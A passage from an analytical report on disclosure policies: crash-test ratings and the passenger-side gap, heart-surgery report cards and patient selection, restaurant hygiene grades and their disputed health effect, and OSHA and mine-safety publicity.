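The RAV4's structure intruded up to 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and its door opened. The Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical with their bumper covers off but also had much more intrusion on the passenger's side, perhaps because their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker metal only on the driver's side.

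Four of the seven SUVs had clearly weaker structures on the side that nobody had tested. Only one SUV earned a good rating, but that slightly overstates the problem. The Encore's structure performed almost identically on both sides, and it lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The CR-V's shortfall was small enough to be normal variation between tests.

IIHS also ran its older test, with 40% overlap, on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. IIHS points out that many models are sold worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run the 40% test on the other side of the car. No other organisation ran the small overlap test. Of the two types of crash, the RAV4 therefore failed to protect its passenger only in the one that nobody had been testing on that side. General progress in car design would not explain this pattern,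 because it would have improved both sides. Seven SUVs and two spot checks make a small sample, but this is some of the most direct evidence in the field that companies respond to the test itself.

Drivers were better protected, and IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, so it would be harsh to call this gaming. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and a buyer had no way of knowing that the good rating applied only to the driver's seat.

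IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and most vehicles now earn a good rating on that side too. Since 2024, IIHS has combined the two sides into one small overlap rating, so a maker can no longer advertise a good driver-side result on its own. IIHS had also considered choosing the side at random, as it did when testing roofs. Makers would then have to strengthen both sides because they couldn't predict which one would be tested, and IIHS would need only one crash per model.

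### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

A crash test is useful only if better results go with less harm on the road, a property called outcome validity. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-recorded frontal crashes. They adjusted for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The difference was 11% for acceptable ratings and 5% for marginal ones, but the 5% was not statistically significant.

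Careful people crash less, and they may also be more likely to buy safe cars. Counting deaths per crash instead of per car helps to correct for this. But the adjustments don't include the age of the car, and better-rated cars tend to be newer, so other improvements may account for part of the 12%.

On the other hand, federal crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the 12% is an average over all frontal crashes, including many that the test was not designed for. If small overlap crashes cause a quarter of the deaths and the rating makes no difference to the rest, a 12% reduction overall implies a 48% reduction in deaths from small overlap crashes. That is probably too high, since a stronger compartment should also help in other frontal crashes, but the benefit in the crashes IIHS was targeting could easily be several times the average.

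The gap between good and acceptable is only one percentage point. Most of the measured benefit came from moving out of the bottom two grades, so a maker that spends heavily to move from acceptable to good may improve its rating more than the car's safety.

Ratings in the older IIHS tests are linked to larger differences in the risk of death. According to IIHS, when a car is hit on its left side, the driver is 70% less likely to die if the car was rated good rather than poor in the original side test. For the original frontal test, the figure is 46% in head-on crashes between similar vehicles. *The New Car Assessment Program* (Hackney, Kahane and Quarles, 1994) reported a significant correlation between results in the government's frontal test and the risk of death for belted drivers. Critics reply that few real crashes are as severe as hitting a rigid wall at 35 mph, and that makers may be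 tuning belts and airbags for that one crash.

### The estimate of 48,352 lives

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated that vehicle improvements in response to IIHS's tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. All three work for IIHS. For each test and year they used this formula:

Lives saved = F × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

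F is the number of people who died that year in the relevant type of crash. E is the effectiveness of a good rating, meaning the percentage by which the death rate is lower in good-rated vehicles than in all the others. G is the share of rated vehicles on the road that had a good rating that year, and G₀ is that share in the starting year.

Suppose 1,000 people died, good-rated vehicles reduce the risk of death by 20% (E), and their share of all vehicles has risen from 10% to 90%. If no vehicle had been rated good, about 1,220 people would have died, which is 1,000 divided by 1 − (0.2 × 0.9). If the share had stayed at 10%, about 1,195 would have died, so the increase saved about 195 lives.

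The original frontal test accounts for 24,920 of the total and the side test for 18,224. The two small overlap tests add 3,777 and the roof test 1,432.

The formula attributes the whole rise from G₀ to G to IIHS's testing. It therefore assumes that without the tests carmakers would have sold the same proportion of good designs in 2024 as when each test began, or as in 1999 for the first one. That is hard to believe, because NHTSA was running its own tests, Congress and the regulators were tightening the law, and safety technology was improving. Schumacher and colleagues tried to separate these influences by counting only vehicles that already had front airbags and, from the relevant model years, side airbags and electronic stability control. They also argue that NHTSA's tests came too early to explain the later improvements. Their five versions of the calculation range from 48,352 to 55,149,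 but all assume that the share of good ratings would otherwise have stayed flat, so the range doesn't include the largest uncertainty.

If some fraction of the rise would have happened anyway, the number of lives saved by the tests falls by the same fraction. If a quarter of it would have happened anyway, the tests saved about 36,000 lives, and if half would have, about 24,000. Nobody knows the right fraction. In its 2024 accounting of lives saved by vehicle technology, NHTSA did not attribute a number of lives directly to either testing programme, except in the first years of its own, because it had already counted the improvements that were happening at the same time.

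The effectiveness figures may also be too high. For the driver-side small overlap test, Schumacher and colleagues use 20% for belted occupants and 25% for unbelted ones, without adjusting for the driver's age or the vehicle's weight. Teoh and Monfort's adjusted figure was 12%, even though they compared cars rated good only with those rated poor, which should make the difference larger. The two studies measure risk differently, but using 12% would cut this test's contribution by at least 40%.

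The calculation could understate the benefit of the ratings, because it leaves out vehicles that IIHS never rated, which may have improved too, and doesn't count any effect IIHS had in encouraging makers to fit side airbags. It could also overstate the benefit, because it leaves out harm to people in other vehicles. GAO reported that some experts said makers had stiffened large vehicles to improve their crash scores, which may have made them more dangerous to the smaller cars they hit.

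The tests very probably saved many lives, since the passenger-side results show that some carmakers did little where nobody was testing. But 48,352 is an estimate of the lives saved by better designs, and testing was only one reason those designs spread. IIHS's claim of a nearly 900-fold return is even weaker, because IIHS divided $538 billion in benefits by the $600 million that insurers gave it and its affiliate, leaving out what carmakers and their customers paid for the stronger cars.

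### Buyers, marketing, insurers and regulators

Most of the evidence that buyers respond to crash ratings comes from dealers. In mid-2013, shortly after publishing small overlap results for small SUVs, IIHS surveyed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships (Cicchino, 2013, *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*). Subaru dealers reported a 14% rise in sales of the Forester, which had done well, while Jeep dealers reported a 2% fall for the Patriot, which was rated poor, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*. These reports are weak evidence because they cover only two models over a short period and come from dealers. If they are right, a good rating raises sales more than a poor one lowers them. Buyers were also responding to a test of only one side of the car, and the Forester later got a marginal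 result on the other side.

Carmakers act as if buyers care about crash ratings. They told GAO that safety had become an important marketing tool, and many advertised their five-star results. Claybrook observed that they usually mentioned the ratings only when the results were flattering. This advertising puts pressure on rivals and means that a carmaker can benefit from a good rating as well as suffer from a bad one. Factories in the toxic release inventory don't have a similar way to benefit from good results.

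Insurers' clearest contribution is to pay for IIHS's tests. They have an interest in fewer injury claims, and their funding means the programme does not depend on carmakers or Congress. This independence has made the programme quicker to change. GAO noted that NHTSA usually invited public comment before altering its own programme and preferred to change the legal standards first, while IIHS could decide internally. When IIHS designed its side test, it informed the carmakers but did not involve them in the decision.

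Regulation has often followed the ratings and made a good result close to a legal minimum. IIHS (2025) gives the example of head restraints, for which the federal government adopted requirements in 2010 that match IIHS's own on height and distance from the head. Roofs are a less clear example, because IIHS began rating them in 2009, the same year the government published a tougher roof standard, which it phased in during the 2010s. IIHS pressed a metal plate down on the roof and gave a good rating if crushing the roof by five inches took a force of at least four times the vehicle's weight. By 2022 virtually every roof earned a good rating, and IIHS dropped the test.

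How much of that was due to the ratings depends on how strict the law was. Schumacher and colleagues at IIHS call the federal requirements similar to those for a good rating in one passage, but place them in the low range of marginal in another. The law alone could have produced most of the strong roofs if its requirements were close to those for a good rating, but if they were only in the low marginal range, makers went well beyond the law and the rating is the likelier reason. Either way, the law covers every new vehicle, including those whose makers don't care about ratings.

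### Weak ratings and missing ones

NHTSA added a side test for the 1997 model year, using a moving barrier about as high as the front of an ordinary car. The agency measured the forces on the dummy's head but didn't count them in its star ratings. IIHS began its own side test in 2003 with a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV, which can reach a person's head. Only about one vehicle in five earned a good rating, and nearly all the others were rated poor. GAO looked at 27 vehicles that IIHS had rated poor, mostly because they had no side airbags, and found that 21 of them had four or five stars from the government.

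For six years makers could earn excellent side ratings without protecting people's heads, and many did. By about 2012, roughly 90% of the vehicles IIHS rated earned a "good" in its side test. The government had proposed stricter side protection rules in 2004 and finalized them in 2007, so the new IIHS test can't explain all of the improvement, but makers did not have to comply fully until the 2015 model year.

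From the start, Euro NCAP published a separate rating for how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, also with up to four stars. The European Commission reported that after years of testing, only one car had earned four stars for pedestrian protection and fewer than 7% had earned three, while five stars for protecting occupants had become typical. Since the same organisation was testing the same makers' cars, the likely reason for the gap is that occupant protection benefits the buyer, while pedestrian protection benefits strangers. The Commission expected pedestrian protection to improve only once legislation took effect.

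Many poorer countries have had no crash ratings, and Claybrook says that carmakers often sell cars there without airbags, anti-lock brakes or stability control. The chairman of Global NCAP, which promotes crash testing worldwide, says that published tests are bringing rapid change in India and Latin America. That fits the rest of the evidence, but these markets also differ from Europe and America in income and law, so we can learn little from the comparison about how much ratings contribute.

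### When almost every car passes

When nearly every car earns a high rating, carmakers have no reason to improve further and buyers cannot use the rating to choose between cars. The US programme had reached this point by 2004, when over 95% of frontal and side crash tests produced four or five stars. NHTSA toughened the criteria for 2011 models, but a further upgrade announced in 2015 had not taken effect by 2019.

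Euro NCAP updates its requirements every three years. IIHS retires or replaces a test once most models do well in it. Its 2021 side test uses a heavier barrier at 37 mph instead of 31 mph, with 82% more energy. IIHS made the test harder because people in cars with good ratings were still dying in side crashes more severe than the original test.

Every vehicle now earns a good rating in the original frontal test, but that test had a dummy only in the driver's seat, and carmakers never extended some of the front-seat improvements to the back. In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver. When IIHS made good back-seat protection a condition of its safety awards in 2025, far fewer models qualified, according to its *News releases*.

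## Death rates of heart surgeons and hygiene grades for restaurants

Surgeons have some choice over whom they treat, and the sickest patients are the most likely to die. A surgeon can therefore lower their published death rate without operating any better, by treating fewer of them. This makes death rates harder to interpret than cars' crash ratings, which come from tests that use the same dummies each time.

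In December 1990, New York State's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked heart artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. In November of that year, Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons. These publications became known as report cards.

### Adjusting for how sick the patients were

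Raw death rates would penalise hospitals that take difficult cases, so New York adjusts them for risk. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of dying from recorded facts such as age, heart function and other illnesses. The sum of those chances is the number of deaths to expect at a hospital, given its patients. Then:

Risk-adjusted death rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × state average death rate

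Suppose the state average is 3% and two hospitals each operate on 500 people.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed deaths | 15 (3.0%) | 10 (2.0%) |
| Expected deaths | 20 | 8 |
| Observed / expected | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.25% | 3.75% |

Hospital B had fewer deaths but gets the worse result, because its patients were healthier and only eight of them should have died.

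Individual surgeons' rates also depend heavily on luck. A surgeon of average skill who operates on 100 average patients a year will average three deaths a year but have five or more in nearly one year out of five. New York reduced this problem by pooling several years of data. Its report on 1994 listed surgeons who had performed more than 200 bypasses over three years, according to *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG* (Cost Management for Cardiac Care, 1997).

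The adjustment relies on what hospitals write in their records. If Hospital B starts recording lung disease or heart failure in more of its patients, its expected deaths might rise from 8 to 12. Its adjusted rate would then fall from 3.75% to 2.5%, with the same ten deaths. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that New York hospitals reported several risk factors much more often after the programme began. Some of the increase may have come from more careful record-keeping that was overdue, which would make comparisons between hospitals fairer. But the increase also makes later years look better than earlier ones if researchers apply the same model to both.

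### How much did deaths fall?

Hannan, Kumar and colleagues, in *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality in New York*, examined all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery alone at the state's 30 hospitals from 1989 to 1992. The risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%, while the unadjusted rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The difference comes from the adjustment, which, based on patients' records, put the average patient's risk of death about a third higher in 1992 than in 1989. Surgeons had improved a great deal if patients really were that much sicker, but if hospitals had mostly become more thorough at recording illness, the true improvement is closer to 21%.

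Bypass surgery was also becoming safer in places that published no results. Ghali and colleagues' *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (1997) found that deaths fell about as much in Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting, as in New York. A national comparison is more favourable to the report cards. Among patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*. On those figures, more than half of New York's improvement would probably have happened without the report cards.

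Hannan later compared regions from 1994 to 1999 in *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*. Those with public reporting or a formal improvement programme tended to have lower death rates. New Jersey was the only region to start its programme during the period and the only one where the adjusted rate fell significantly. This is encouraging, but the comparison groups public reporting with improvement programmes, so it can't show how much publication contributed.

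### Turning away the sickest

All these figures count deaths only among people who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the patients most likely to die, the death rate falls, even if no one operates any better and those patients die without surgery.

Risk adjustment should reduce the incentive to turn away high-risk patients, because they add more to a surgeon's expected deaths, but it does not remove the incentive, because a surgeon can see things that the database does not record. Suppose the model gives two groups of patients a 5% chance of dying, and the surgeon can tell that the true chance is 2% in one group and 8% in the other. A surgeon who accepted 100 patients from the first group and none from the second would expect two deaths, compared with the model's five. If the state average were 3%, the surgeon's adjusted rate would be 1.2%. Even with a perfect model, a cautious surgeon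 would have a reason to refuse risky patients, since a couple of unlucky deaths could ruin a reputation.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. In the same research, 59% of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

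To check whether this had happened, Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to follow everyone over 65 who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, and patients usually stay at the hospital where they first arrive, so surgeons have little influence over who is in this group. The researchers measured how ill patients already were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year. The table shows the change in that cost between 1990 and 1994, adjusted for inflation.

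| | All heart attack patients | Bypass patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | +8.5% | −7.0% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | +8.6% | −1.6% |
| All states except New York and Pennsylvania | +9.4% | +0.1% |

Heart attack patients became more expensive at about the same rate everywhere, but surgeons in the two states with report cards were operating on people who had previously needed less care. The report cards also seem to have raised a heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1%. All of the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients became less likely to have angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon, even though the report cards did not cover it. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals had become more cautious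 about invasive treatment in general for very sick people.

Healthier patients gained little from the additional surgery. Among sicker patients, those who had been in hospital the year before, the share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4%. Their death rate rose by about 0.8 points under one assumption about when New York's report cards took effect, but did not rise significantly under the other. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least at first.

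When they used the older method and looked only at bypass patients, they found that deaths within a year had fallen by about one percentage point, much as earlier researchers had reported. They attributed this to surgeons operating on healthier people. A reader of any similar success story should therefore ask what happened to everyone who needed the service, including those who did not get it.

Other evidence seems to favour the report cards. According to *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes*, critics said that New York surgeons were sending high-risk patients out of state. California Healthline reports that the share of New Yorkers having bypasses out of state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and that elderly heart attack patients became more likely to get the operation. This evidence counts against the critics' claim. It doesn't refute Dranove and colleagues, because they also found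 more operations overall, and because a patient whom every surgeon refuses does not appear in the out-of-state figures.

The estimates of harm have limits too. Only two states published such report cards, so other changes in those states could have distorted the results, although the results changed little when the researchers allowed for a separate trend there. The researchers also used past hospital bills to measure how ill patients were, which is a crude measure. The data cover at most the first four years of the report cards, when weak surgeons had not had much time to retrain or stop doing the operation. The report cards also had one clear benefit, since more of the sickest heart attack patients ended up at teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them.

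Refusing a patient is an easy cosmetic fix that is almost impossible to detect, because a surgeon can nearly always give a medical reason. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has a particular operation, so that patients who are refused surgery still count in the figures. California and Wisconsin reported by illness, and the researchers found no robust evidence of similar selection there. Heart attack patients in those states also had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. But the two states used less detailed data that may have had little influence on doctors, so these results only weakly support reporting by illness.

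### Reputation among colleagues

Surgeons may improve after a bad report card more because they learn how they compare with their peers than because they could lose patients. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) studied the surgeons in Pennsylvania's report cards, who already had some idea of their own results. It found that their response to the new information about how they compared with their peers was about four times as large as their response to expected changes in patient demand.

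This resembles Tomar's finding that plant managers cut greenhouse gas emissions after comparing their plants with others. If the pattern holds more widely, a harm metric can change behaviour even when customers ignore it, as long as the people responsible for the harm think the comparison is fair and care how they rank. This may apply less well to large companies, where the metric doesn't reflect any one person's skill.

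### Grade cards in Los Angeles

Restaurants have less control over who falls ill from their food, and for years their hygiene grades looked like the best proof that disclosure works. On January 16, 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card with a letter grade based on their latest inspection score. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A. Restaurants had to display the card in areas the county governed directly. In most of the county's 88 cities, displaying it was voluntary until the city passed its own law.

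*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. In 1998 alone, they fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% elsewhere in the state.

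This appeared to complete the action cycle, from a card in a window to fewer sick people. Fung and colleagues rated the Los Angeles grades highly because of it. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

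### An outbreak before the grades

Ho and colleagues began re-examining the finding while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grading in Seattle and surrounding King County. They noticed that hospital admissions for food-borne illness varied so much from year to year that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009. They also collected the illness reports that California requires from doctors and laboratories, which cover many more cases. In the late 1990s Los Angeles had about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, but 1,701 laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

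The longer record shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It peaked in Southern California around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data began, and had little effect in the north. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Los Angeles introduced its grades as the outbreak was subsiding.

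Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants. Its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, from 20.3 to 12.0 per 100,000 people, while the rate in Los Angeles fell by 20%, from 20.0 to 16.1. Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test, applying the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. The estimated effect was about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

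Jin and Leslie's model also had a technical flaw. It used hospital admissions for other digestive problems, such as ulcers and appendicitis, as a second comparison. The model let food-borne and other digestive admissions follow different trends in Los Angeles, but assumed that both followed the same trend outside it. In the rest of Southern California, food-borne admissions actually fell by 0.19 log points (about 17%), while other digestive admissions rose by 0.09. The changes in Los Angeles were almost identical, −0.19 and +0.08, so the grades made no visible difference. But replacing both outside trends with their average, −0.05, makes food-borne admissions in Los Angeles appear to fall unusually fast and other digestive admissions rise unusually fast. Together the two errors create an apparent effect of about −0.28, or a 24% reduction.

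The next table shows how much of the effect of compulsory cards remained as Ho and colleagues corrected these problems. The original analysis left out Campylobacter, the other leading bacterial cause of food poisoning.

| Compared with | Model | Years | Effect (log points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of California | Original | 1995–1999 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Rest of California | Corrected | 1995–1999 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
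| Rest of California | Corrected | 1993–2009 | −0.13 | 0.06 |
| Rest of California | Corrected, with campylobacter | 1993–2009 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Rest of Southern California | Corrected | 1995–1999 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Fixing the model alone therefore leaves a sizeable effect, but the effect disappears when the comparison group consists of places that had the same outbreak. The last row is the most informative, but its standard error is large enough that a true reduction of 15% would not be surprising. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier summary that sound versions of the analysis can't reliably detect even substantial effects. Little evidence remains that grade cards reduced illness in Los Angeles, but the reanalysis doesn't prove that they failed.

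### The reply, and a randomised trial

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion. They found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, which could explain the second result.

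*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) quotes Jin and Leslie as accepting that results from the corrected model are "more trustworthy". Handan-Nader and Ho doubt that the effect in other counties was a spillover from Los Angeles. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Inspectors also needed months to visit Los Angeles's 20,000 or so restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared there first and reached other counties later. But the model shows an equally large effect across the region in the first quarter of 1998. Illness had also been falling since 1994, well before anyone could have responded to a grade.

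The outbreak is a much better explanation. Some spillover is still possible, for example if restaurant chains raised their standards across the region. Comparing Los Angeles with its neighbours would then understate any benefit from the cards. Jin and Leslie also acknowledge that media attention, political pressure and other changes to the county's inspection system make it hard to isolate the cards' effect.

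The Seattle trial avoided most of these problems by introducing grading to different areas at different times, in random order. It was designed to have an 85% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in reported illnesses, and it found no evidence of any health benefit. It could have missed a much smaller benefit, and Seattle's restaurants may have had less room for improvement than those in Los Angeles in 1997.

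Supporters of grading can also cite a survey, described in Food Safety Magazine, in which food safety agencies that graded inspections reported 61% fewer outbreaks and 25% fewer salmonella cases than agencies that did not. But agencies that choose to grade probably differ in other ways, such as budget and staffing, and a 61% difference is too large to attribute to a posted grade. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, which encourages cities to adopt grading, cites a 13.1% fall in hospital admissions in Los Angeles. That number comes from a later version of Jin and Leslie's analysis, which Ho and colleagues say also failed to account for the outbreak.

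### Inspectors who round up

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the cards may well have changed how restaurants and diners behaved. But higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, because inspectors can become more generous.

Inspectors are most tempted to be lenient near a grade boundary. A Los Angeles restaurant with violations worth 11 points scores 89 and gets a B, so it may lose customers and argue with the inspector. If the inspector overlooks a two-point violation, the restaurant scores 91 and gets an A. After the city introduced grade cards, scores clustered at 90 and just above. Restaurants that did just enough work to earn an A would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone can't distinguish cleaner kitchens from more lenient inspections. Illness data could have helped, which is partly why the disputed finding mattered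 so much. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure policies, says there is some evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time.

*Fudging the nudge* (Ho, 2012) found grade inflation in San Diego, where nearly every restaurant had an A. Crash ratings also stopped being useful once most cars passed, but engineers had measured real improvements in those cars.

New York City began giving restaurants letter grades in 2010, but scores varied so much from one inspector to another that a good result was a poor predictor of how clean the restaurant would be at its next inspection. Grading also led inspectors to spend more time settling disputes over grades and less on the restaurants that posed the greatest health risks.

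## Publicised violations in workplaces, mines and water systems

Like the Los Angeles grade cards, three other American policies used new ways to deliver information that the government already held: fines for unsafe workplaces, mine safety records and violations of drinking water standards. Researchers have used these policies to estimate the effect of delivery separately from the effect of the information itself.

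### Press releases about large fines

In 2016, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections, covering less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they oversee. OSHA puts the results in an online database, but a manager has little reason to look up a nearby company's fines. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). About 1% of inspections led to a fine that large. The offices sent the releases, which described the violations in detail, to local newspapers and the trade press.

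Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, tested whether the press releases changed the behaviour of companies they did not name. Economists call this general deterrence, and call the effect on the named company specific deterrence. Simply comparing workplaces near heavily fined employers with other workplaces would mislead, because employers with very large fines are unusual and their neighbours may be too. Johnson therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares workplaces near employers fined just above the cut-off for a press release with those near employers fined just below it. An employer with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but is more likely to be the subject of a press release. If workplaces near the first employer improve more, the publicity is the likely reason.

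The method fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off they fall on, as Los Angeles restaurants or their inspectors may have done at 90 points. But OSHA never announced its cut-off to employers, and fines did not bunch on either side of it.

OSHA often broke its own rule, so fines just above the cut-off were only 24 percentage points more likely to lead to a press release than fines just below it. According to Johnson's *Online Appendix*, later inspections in the same industry within 5 km found 0.40 fewer violations if the original fine was just above the cut-off rather than just below. If press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by about 1.7 per inspection (0.40 / 0.24), a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 just below the cut-off.

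| Workplaces in the same industry within | Fewer violations per inspection | Percentage fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 36% |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73% is a rough figure. Its margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations per inspection, and the upper end is more than the number there were at the start.

The existence of an effect is much better established than its size. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017) found that the effect disappeared when he moved the cut-off to arbitrary amounts. In data from before 2009, the effect appeared only in the two OSHA regions that already used a $40,000 cut-off, so nothing else about a fine of that size seems to be responsible. Nearby workplaces in other industries did not improve, which makes a general local trend unlikely. The results were also similar for inspections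 that OSHA had planned in advance, which matters because a press release might prompt complaints and so change which workplaces OSHA visits.

Johnson also tested whether serious accidents fell, by counting the inspections that OSHA makes after a death or after an accident that puts at least three workers in hospital. Over three years, areas around employers just above the cut-off had 0.13 fewer of these inspections than areas around employers just below it, a drop of 47%. The drop is encouraging, but its size is hard to believe. Crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by about 20 percentage points, so each release would have to have prevented about 0.65 serious accidents in areas that would otherwise have had about 0.28. Because such accidents are rare, luck could easily have inflated the estimate.

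### One press release or 210 inspections

Johnson's best-known claim is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. He explained the calculation to the trade magazine Safety+Health for its article *'Regulation by Shaming'*. In the three years after a release, OSHA makes about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 km, and they find about 30% fewer violations. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. That gives 311 × 0.30 / 0.48, or 194, which is close to the published 210.

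The 2017 version of the paper put the number at 40 because it counted only workplaces within 5 km. The margin of error on the 30% alone allows a number from about 50 to 340. The comparison favours press releases in one respect, because it counts their effect on other workplaces but assumes that an inspection improves only the workplace OSHA visits. However, it uses 48% for the effect of an inspection, which is the top of the range of estimates, and a lower figure would favour press releases. OSHA can't issue a press release without first inspecting a workplace, so publicity can't replace inspections.

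Comparing employers on either side of the press-release cut-off accounts for most other influences on safety, and violations were still lower two to three years later. This evidence weakens two objections from Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008. He told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release, and he doubted that the effect would last. His stronger point was that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a small fine got no press release.

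### Whom the employers feared

Johnson thinks employers were mostly worried about their own workers, who might quit or demand better conditions after reading about the dangers of their industry. A release reduced violations within 10 km by about 1.8 per inspection where unions were relatively common, but had no effect where they were rarer. It also had no effect in states with right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues. This is some evidence for Johnson's explanation, but heavily unionised places also differ in their industries and politics, which might account for the pattern instead.

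Business customers can apply pressure too. A flavourings manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its safety violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Local newspapers seem to have been important in spreading news of violations. A press release reduced violations by about 1.3 per inspection where the main paper served few postcodes, and so was more likely to print the story, compared with 0.4 elsewhere.

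Another possibility is that employers became more afraid of OSHA. David Michaels, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2017, expected the releases to remind them that an inspector might come. Johnson argues that managers preparing for an inspection would have concentrated on the rules the fined employer had broken. Violations of those rules and violations of all other rules each fell by 0.22 per inspection. But violations of those rules were rarer to begin with, so they fell by 25%, compared with 15% for the rest. The difference in percentages could be due to chance, but the test doesn't rule out fear of inspectors as part of the explanation.

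The evidence on the named companies themselves is weaker. They had fewer violations at later inspections overall, but the difference was not statistically significant once Johnson excluded inspections that followed an accident, complaint or referral.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Investors could already look up a mine's safety record in public government data. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, required mine owners to repeat that record in their financial reports if they were registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared the mines of registered owners with those of unregistered owners.

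Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, summarises the results for 151 registered owners. Relative to the other mines, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries fell by 13%. Counting citations per hour prevents a mine from appearing to improve just because inspectors spent less time there. Output per worker also fell. This is a drawback, but it would be expected if miners were taking more time over safety, and it makes a purely cosmetic fix less likely.

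The main evidence that investors paid attention comes from share prices. An earlier version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, looked at imminent danger orders, which inspectors issue when a hazard could kill or seriously injure miners at any moment. When a company disclosed one to investors, its value fell by 0.39% on average. Bui objected to similar research on toxic releases because every company's figures came out on the same day. That objection is weaker here because the orders concern individual mines.

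Still, the fall in price does not by itself show that the new form of disclosure mattered, because a dangerous mine is bad news however investors hear of it. Christensen and colleagues also compared the market's reactions to citations and found signs that the financial reports made investors more aware of safety. They examined mutual funds' holdings too, and concluded that greater awareness was a likely explanation for the improvement in the mines.

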